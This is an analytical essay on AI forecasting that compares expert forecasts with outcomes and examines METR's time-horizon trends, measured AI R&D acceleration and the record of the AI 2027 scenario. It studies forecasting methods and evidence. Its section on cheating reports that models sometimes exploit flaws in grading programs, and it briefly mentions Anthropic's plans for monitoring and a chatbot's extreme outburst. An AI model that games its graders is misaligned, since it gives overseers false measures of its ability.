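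#### Forecasts that events have already tested

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median specialist expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. The institute concluded that the median specialist was substantially underestimating progress.

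The apparent five-year miss rests on very few problems. A reader commented that the set had only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the forecast amounted to about two. Even if the 15 were a random sample of similar problems, five successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The rules also count the best score on any version of the changing set, so luck can only raise the result. The specialists' forecast was too low under those rules, but the result is weaker evidence about AI ability than it looks.

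Forecasts about FrontierMath provide stronger evidence. In mid-2025 the median specialist expected the best score on its three easier tiers to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems from the fourth and hardest tier. A model that solves nearly all of those problems would almost certainly pass 75% on the easier tiers, so both groups' forecasts were probably too low, the public's more so. The median specialist also gave only a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. If mathematicians confirm the apparent solution of September 2026, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.64.

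In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI models could complete with 80% success. The best time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Group | Time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
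| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, which measures time horizons, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast for December and 18 minutes below the specialists'. It is too early to rank the groups on this question, because the year is not over and the medians of specialists and superforecasters differ by only six minutes.

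The forecasts in the two columns are hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the time horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, yet the median specialist expected this in 2030. The public's first answer also implies eight hours by the end of 2027, ten years earlier than its second answer. The medians of separate questions need not come from the same people, but both groups seem to have expected growth to slow sharply just after the period covered by the first question. Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake when they thought every year that the pace could not last.

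Superforecasters have since moved closer to the specialists. Both groups twice rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months and the specialists' from 7.86 to 8.06.

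The panel also considered how AI would perform on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark comparing AI systems with superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in how people read the result. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters, but the evidence did not show that they were better. The 2028 forecast therefore no longer looks bold, though it could still prove right.

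#### Differences between employers

People who work for AI companies might know more than other specialists, or they might be more optimistic. Murphy and colleagues looked for differences between four types of specialist: people in the AI industry, economists, academics and policy staff. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 if the comparisons were independent, which they are not. The paper therefore reports no systematic difference between people in industry and the other three groups.

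This does not rule out a difference between the leading AI companies and everyone else. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry specialists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the answers of the other 56 could hide an unusual view among those 20. Staff of a wider group of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. The researchers gave these staff members' answers extra weight, which corrects the proportion but adds no information about the people who declined.

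Even a separate result for the 20 would be imprecise. For example, the panel forecast what share of American working hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030. The middle half of the specialists' answers ran from 9% to 30%. If the 20 disagreed as much as the whole panel did, the uncertainty about their group's true median would cover nearly all of that range. The institute would need several times as many people from AI companies to detect a moderate difference between employers.

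### Limits of the comparison

Company leaders have seldom answered these questions, so Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's forecasts with leaders' public statements. They acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable, but the gap is still wide. Leaders spoke of human-level or better AI arriving between 2026 and 2029, while the average specialist gave a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 a 23% chance.

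The 23% is a forecast of the share of panellists who would choose the rapid scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of progress. It is easy to misread as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, should answer 25%. The institute revised its report and its Effective Altruism Forum post, *Introducing LEAP*, after commenters there pointed out the difference.

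Rewording a survey question can change the answers even when the meaning stays the same. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked how many years it would take for human-level AI to have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 40. When the question was how likely it was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%, as Levermore notes. A difference between two surveys may therefore come from their wording, so comparisons within one survey are safer.

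Forecasts on different AI benchmarks also tend to be right or wrong together, because one model can raise several scores at once. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Someone who expected such a model would have done well on both questions with one correct guess. Five benchmark questions may therefore provide little more evidence of a forecaster's skill than two unrelated questions would.

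Most of these AI results, like Todd's ranking, come from a period of fast progress, which makes people who expect it look like better forecasters than they are. The 2022 climate questions show that expecting progress can make forecasts less accurate in a slower field.

### Correcting a group's next forecast

A group whose last forecast was too low may be too low again. Its error combined a lasting bias, such as a habit of expecting growth to slow, with a one-off surprise, such as an unusually good model. A correction to the group's next forecast should adjust only for the lasting bias.

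For quantities such as revenue, it helps to measure each error as the outcome divided by the forecast. Let *E* be the typical past error, calculated as a geometric mean so that being twice too high and twice too low cancel out. Let *n* be the number of independent past questions, and let *k* be the variance of one-off surprises divided by the variance of lasting bias between groups, both on a logarithmic scale. If both follow bell curves and the forecaster has no other reason to suspect a bias, she should multiply the group's next forecast by

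*E*^(*n* / (*n* + *k*)).

With *k* at 1, she corrects for half of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, after one question and five sixths after five. If the one-off surprises on different questions have a correlation of *r*, *n* questions count as only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5, five questions count as about 1.7.

Suppose a group like the AI Digest respondents now forecasts a run rate of $100 billion. The respondents' revenue forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of 1.9, or 1.4 after correcting the outdated starting figure.

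| Past evidence | Corrected forecast |
| --- | --- |
| One question, too low by a factor of 1.9 | $138 billion |
| The same question with the right starting figure, too low by 1.4 | $118 billion |
| Five related questions (correlation 0.5), typically too low by 1.4 | $123 billion |
| Five independent questions, typically too low by 1.4 | $132 billion |

The second row is the best guide to that group's next revenue forecast if the survey now supplies a current starting figure. All four rows depend on *k* being 1. If surprises vary more than lasting biases, the correction should be smaller.

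The same respondents' benchmark forecasts give almost no reason for a correction. The ratios of actual to forecast gains have a geometric mean of 1.08. There are only five ratios, ranging from 0.56 to 1.74, so the uncertainty around that mean runs from about 0.6 to 1.8, and wider if the questions are related. Raising every forecast gain by half to correct for earlier underestimates would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but made the other three worse.

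Levermore tried the same kind of adjustment on the 2016 forecasts. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.26 or 0.27. Even a factor of 1.2 made it worse in both directions. The researchers who made those forecasts had been wrong about particular tasks but not too early or too late overall, so a general correction could only make their forecasts less accurate.

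The case for an upward correction is stronger for the Forecasting Research Institute's specialists. Their 2025 benchmark forecasts were too low on LiveCodeBench Pro and almost certainly too low on FrontierMath, and the specialists in the 2022 tournament made the same error on several other tests. A forecaster could reasonably raise the specialists' next forecast of a benchmark score, but by less than their past error, since many of them have seen the same results and may already have adjusted. She should not correct their forecasts about jobs until enough of those can be checked against outcomes, because specialists who underestimate AI's test scores do not necessarily misjudge how many people employers will hire.

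## The disputed slope of AI progress

The specialists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected time horizons to double about every seven months during 2026. METR's measurements are consistent with both that doubling time and one of less than three months, and choosing between them can move a forecast by more than a year.

### METR's series

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon as a measure of AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in the time skilled people need, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the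 answers.

In January 2026, METR (2026) measured 14 models again on a larger set of tasks. These are some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
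| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

In March METR corrected a mistake that had made recent time-horizon estimates up to 20% too high. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos with an estimate of 16 hours or more, but METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

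The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts and on which tasks METR uses:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The old and new estimates since 2023 cover mostly the same models. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

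Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly close to four months. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, settled on 4 and 4.5 months. Naam describes a rule of thumb that gives a similar figure. Each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success has coincided with a rise of about five points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, which implies three doublings a year, or one every four months.

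### From a slope to a date

If a time horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows from *H*₀ to *H*₁ in

*t* = *T* × log₂(*H*₁ / *H*₀).

Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167 / 16)). That would take about 24 months with a doubling time of seven months, 13.5 months with one of four months, and 10 months with one of 89 days. METR tested Mythos in March 2026, so AI models would be able to complete half of all month-long tasks of this kind by March 2028, the end of April 2027 or January 2027, respectively.

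These dates are less precise than they look. METR's intervals extend about a factor of two either way for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 20% either way for the doubling time since 2023. If the starting point and slope are that uncertain and their errors are independent, the 80% interval for the wait runs from the median divided by 1.28 to the median multiplied by 1.28.

A forecaster also doesn't have to choose one slope. She can give each a probability, such as 25% for seven months, 50% for four and 25% for 89 days, and combine the three distributions:

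| Doubling time | Early end of 80% interval | Median | Late end of 80% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 8 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 4 months | 11 months | 13.5 months | 17 months |
| 7 months | 19 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| All three, weighted | 9 months | 14 months | 25 months |

Her median is almost the same as with a four-month doubling time, but her interval is more than twice as wide, running from December 2026 to April 2028. Averaging the slopes first would hide this extra uncertainty. It would also give her two possible answers, because the weighted average of the doubling times is 4.5 months, while averaging doublings per year gives 4.1 months.

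Recent results should influence how much weight each slope gets. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Mythos test 13 months later, the time horizon rose from one hour to at least 16 hours, doubling every 3.3 months or faster. With a doubling time of seven months, it would have reached only 3.6 hours. Recent progress has been faster than the seven-month slope, so giving that slope a 25% weight means expecting a one-in-four chance of a slowdown.

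### Todd's two errors

Todd attributes many of his forecasting errors to two mistakes. One was that in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last, he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Over 18 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows sixfold, and one that doubles every four months grows 23-fold. A forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is 12-fold growth, which is wrong by a factor of about two whichever trend continues.

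If both trends are equally likely, 12-fold is still a reasonable single number. But it would be a mistake to treat it as the most likely outcome, or to give a range around it so narrow that it leaves out both trends. Todd also says he gave too little weight to further acceleration, which even a forecaster who had chosen the newer trend could have missed.

His other mistake was to read gains on benchmarks in percentage points. He used to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, but now treats it as equal to one from 10% to 20%. Comparing ratios works well for low scores but fails for high ones, because a score of 60% cannot double. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A rise from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, as do rises from 10% to 18.5% and from 50% to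 67%.

Log-odds also suit METR's method, which uses a logistic curve. As long as that curve keeps its shape, each doubling of the time horizon adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, those log-odds rise in a straight line over time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 gives success rates for AI agents on real research tasks. The last three columns below extend the March-to-October gains by another seven months.

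| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 | May 2027, same gain in points | May 2027, same gain in log-odds | May 2027, same ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 69% | 71% | 92% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 57% | 66% | 94% |

The shorter and longer tasks gained almost the same number of percentage points, but the longer tasks gained more in log-odds. Extrapolating the ratios would imply that the longer tasks become easier than the shorter ones, which is hard to believe. Even log-odds can mislead near 100%, because faulty questions may stop any model from getting a perfect score.

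Todd's forecast for FrontierMath shows how large such errors can become. After joining the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, he predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterward, though the record since then is short.

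### How AI Futures revised its dates

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts several times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) focused on the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. Both shortened their previous doubling time of 5.5 months because METR's new tasks gave a steeper trend, new models had stayed on the fast trend, and they had analysed the older data further.

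Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This change accounts for part of his revision, since it removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the doubling time stays at four months.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to measure progress not by time horizon but by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that no one knew which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at that time and 20 for an Automated Coder, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months. That amount had to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

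However, uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo drew partly on a survey of Anthropic staff in which the average answer was 4, while METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, though it considered those figures too low. If the true uplift in August was 1.2, the same calculation would give 33 months, a year longer.

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. In August, the earliest forecast had been Kokotajlo's, which gave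 a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029.

In Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November had less than a 4% chance. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and in these the median arrival date was February 2027. This step is risky because when such an unlikely result occurs, the model may be wrong, and the surviving simulations are likely to have unusual settings. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

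Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These agree fairly well but are not independent, because several rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. Zvi accepts much of the evidence but, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that small changes in how quickly progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

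### Felt and measured acceleration

In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI progress had become drastically faster. In the system card (technical report) for a new model that month, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI.

Both statements can be true, because progress can be 1.5 times as fast, which many people would call drastic, without having doubled. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September. Anthropic's test was also narrower than Amodei's claim, since it required a lasting doubling caused by AI. Anthropic had a reason to define the test carefully, because it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one,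 as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

METR's later investigation, for which its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, found more acceleration than the September estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a result quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

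AI contributed 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, so AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That central estimate is less than a doubling, although the uncertainty easily allows for one. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Amodei also sees models before the public does. METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi argues that these models rule out a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, which is how someone could read the released models alone. Steady exponential growth can also feel like acceleration.

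In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a far larger change than METR measured. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But a large speed-up for employees can mean a modest one for the company. If AI makes 45% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 59% as long and progress is 1.7 times as fast.

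*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

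*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no scale of AI ability guarantees that every point represents the same amount of improvement. If a point at the top of an index represents half as much improvement as a point lower down, scores can rise twice as fast while ability improves at the old pace. Faster-rising scores on one index are therefore stronger evidence of faster progress if other measures speed up at the same time.

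Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the evidence could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

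### The case against extending the line

#### Few long tasks

METR's January set contained 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The top of the curve therefore depends on little data, even though METR has since added longer tasks.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that would move a forecast date by about five months. The slope could still be biased if METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, because it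 would then have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical professional.

Some stretches of the scale may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. So going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4. But the four doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos all came after that easy stretch and were at least as fast.

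#### Cheating and the success rate

AI models sometimes cheat on tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks their work. METR searches for such runs and people review them, but the measured time horizon still depends on how METR scores them. Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. If the 50% time horizon was exactly 16 hours, and one fifth of the successes on 16-hour tasks came from cheating, counting those as failures would lower the success rate on these tasks from 50% to 40%. Assuming success fell with task length at the rate implied by the two original time horizons, the 50% time horizon would then be about 10 hours.

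A success rate of 50% is too low for most work that nobody checks. At 80% success, the time horizon would have to double 5.8 times to grow from 3.1 hours to a working month, which would take 23 months if it doubled every four months. Models would then reach a working month at 80% success in February 2028, almost ten months after reaching it at 50%. For 99% success, the same curve would imply a time horizon of about four minutes for Mythos. METR does not report that figure because it would need many more short tasks to measure it accurately.

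METR found similar trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success, but results on OpenAI's real research tasks suggest that the two can grow at different rates. Fitting a logistic curve to the success rates for OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. By the same method, the 80% horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks and the 80% figures lie well outside the range they cover.

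Naam reaches a similar figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives time horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag METR's trend by five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and professionals who already know the project work much faster.

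METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check, and AI companies can train models directly on such tasks. In the November update, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of when AI will be able to choose a good research project.

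#### Limits of supply

Progress may slow when companies can no longer scale up training as quickly. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that this would happen in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase the amount tenfold by raising that share to 10%. Once the share is 50%, a tenfold increase requires at least five times as much total compute.

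METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of an important limit on compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. METR's view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation. No slowdown had appeared in Anthropic's data by October 2026, so forecasters should consider a slowdown in 2026 less likely but cannot rule one out for 2027.

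### Data that would show a break

The forecaster who gave the three slopes weights of 25%, 50% and 25% can decide now how she would react to new results. If METR tests a leading model in March 2027, a year after Mythos, the three slopes imply 50% time horizons of about 52, 130 and 275 hours. Suppose the result is as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, as is the starting figure of 16 hours, and the two errors are independent. Her weights would then change as follows:

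| Time horizon in March 2027 | Weight on 7 months | Weight on 4 months | Weight on 89 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 hours | 68% | 32% | Under 1% |
| 130 hours | 9% | 77% | 13% |
| 275 hours | Under 1% | 41% | 59% |

A single result can nearly rule out a slope at the far end of the range, but it leaves considerable doubt between neighbouring slopes. Two or three models in a row below 52 hours would be good evidence of a slowdown, if METR used the same tasks and companies kept adding compute as before. A pause for safety reasons could also lower the results, even if progress had not hit a technical limit. Several results well above 275 hours, from more than one company, would suggest that progress had become faster than even the 89-day slope implies.

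An upward break has already appeared in a related series, which measures the length of the tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that such time horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is uncertain because the model solved nearly all of the team's tasks, but even the bottom of the paper's wider range, eight minutes, is above the 2028 forecast.

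OpenAI's success rates on the two groups of research tasks can provide another test. If the trend in log-odds continues, they should reach about 71% and 66% in May 2027. If they are still near 46% and 35%, progress on those tasks will have stalled, regardless of benchmark results. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also proposed tracking perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text and so doesn't depend on estimates of how long tasks take people.

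*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests deciding in advance which events should lead planners to reconsider longer timelines. Its examples are AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second example needs a definition to be usable, because Anthropic's published figures for AI's part in the company's research already range from zero to 90%, depending on what counts.

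## The AI 2027 scenario: telling an event from its details

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story with dated events in which AI outperforms people at every task by the end of 2027. It contains so many details that a few are almost bound to be wrong. Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI, and Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme.

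### What the scenario claimed

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads its rivals by three to nine months. In 2025, the first AI agents are impressive in theory but unreliable at work. OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. In mid-2026 China begins to nationalise its AI research. By the end of the year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and OpenBrain has taken in $35 billion that year. During 2027 its models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans. The story then splits into two endings, with the race either continuing or slowing down.

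AI 2027 expresses more confidence in its forecast through the end of 2026 than in the rest, because that part mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the scenario, AI starts to accelerate its own development in 2027, and AI 2027 says this could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than described.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 as a story partly because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". Describing a whole path made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed, and concrete predictions would let others check later who had been right. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and threw away a complete first version. Kokotajlo had tried the method before, in a scenario he wrote in August 2021. He got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping controls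 on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true than specific ones, but that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. He and his co-authors therefore aimed for the most plausible story they could write at the scenario's level of detail.

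### The most likely year and the median year

When the scenario appeared, 2027 was its authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. Their median forecasts were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. They considered moving the story back by a year, but the rewriting would have taken a long time and changed little in the argument.

The most likely year in a forecast can be well before the median, because the event could come decades after the median but only a few years before it. Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 gives a median wait of four years and an 80% interval from 1.4 to 11 years, with probabilities that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Her median date is April 2029, but her most likely year is 2027, with a 17% chance, compared with 15% for 2028 and 13% for 2026. She still thinks there is a 68% chance that the event will come after 2027.

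The most likely path also tends to leave out setbacks. Suppose ten unrelated setbacks, such as a chip shortage or a government ban, each have a 10% chance of slowing AI down. The most likely path contains none of them, because each is unlikely. But the chance of avoiding all ten is only 35%, so someone who plans around that path will usually expect advances too early.

When the authors later revised their forecasts, the Washington Post and other newspapers compared the old modal year with the new medians. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to this comparison, which in Kokotajlo's case adds a year to the apparent delay. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took the later dates as confirmation that AGI would not arrive in 2027. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier. Even so, *Quickly, There’s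 No Time* warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline when it is one possibility among several.

### How the scenario has done so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each measured quantity, they estimated the pace of actual change relative to the scenario, where 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
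| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | 1.5-fold by early 2026 | Behind pace |

The overall figure of about 65% depends on the averaging method. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was close to schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, since they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. By August 2026 the range was 70% to 90%.

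In the scenario, the takeoff from AI that automates all coding to superintelligence runs from 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 49 months after publication, or December 2027 to May 2029. At 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, it would begin between March and October 2027. These dates assume that the takeoff would keep the same pace as the easily measured quantities, which is far from certain.

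Revenue grew faster than AI 2027 predicted. According to Todd, the scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by late July. The scenario's fictional company grows from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion a year later. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $65 billion around the end of February 2027, about seven months after Anthropic did. AI 2027 used an invented company, so Anthropic overtaking OpenAI doesn't count against the forecast. Even if it had named OpenAI, that company's run rate of nearly $50 billion in October would have been slightly above the scenario's figure.

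The scenario's descriptions are harder to grade than its numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo counted as correct their prediction that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but few people would use them. The race was closer than they had expected, with the leader at most two months ahead. They had also written that AI models would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 without a user's encouragement. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly provoked it, so Lifland and Kokotajlo left open whether their prediction was wrong.

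By August the group judged that the "Coding Automation" chapter, on early 2026, had held up well but the one on China had not. They knew of no sign that the Chinese government had merged its companies' AI projects. Their largest error was in predicting how many people would see AI as an important issue. One commenter pointed out that public awareness is irrelevant to how fast the technology moves, and that leaving it out would have shortened the group's forecasts.

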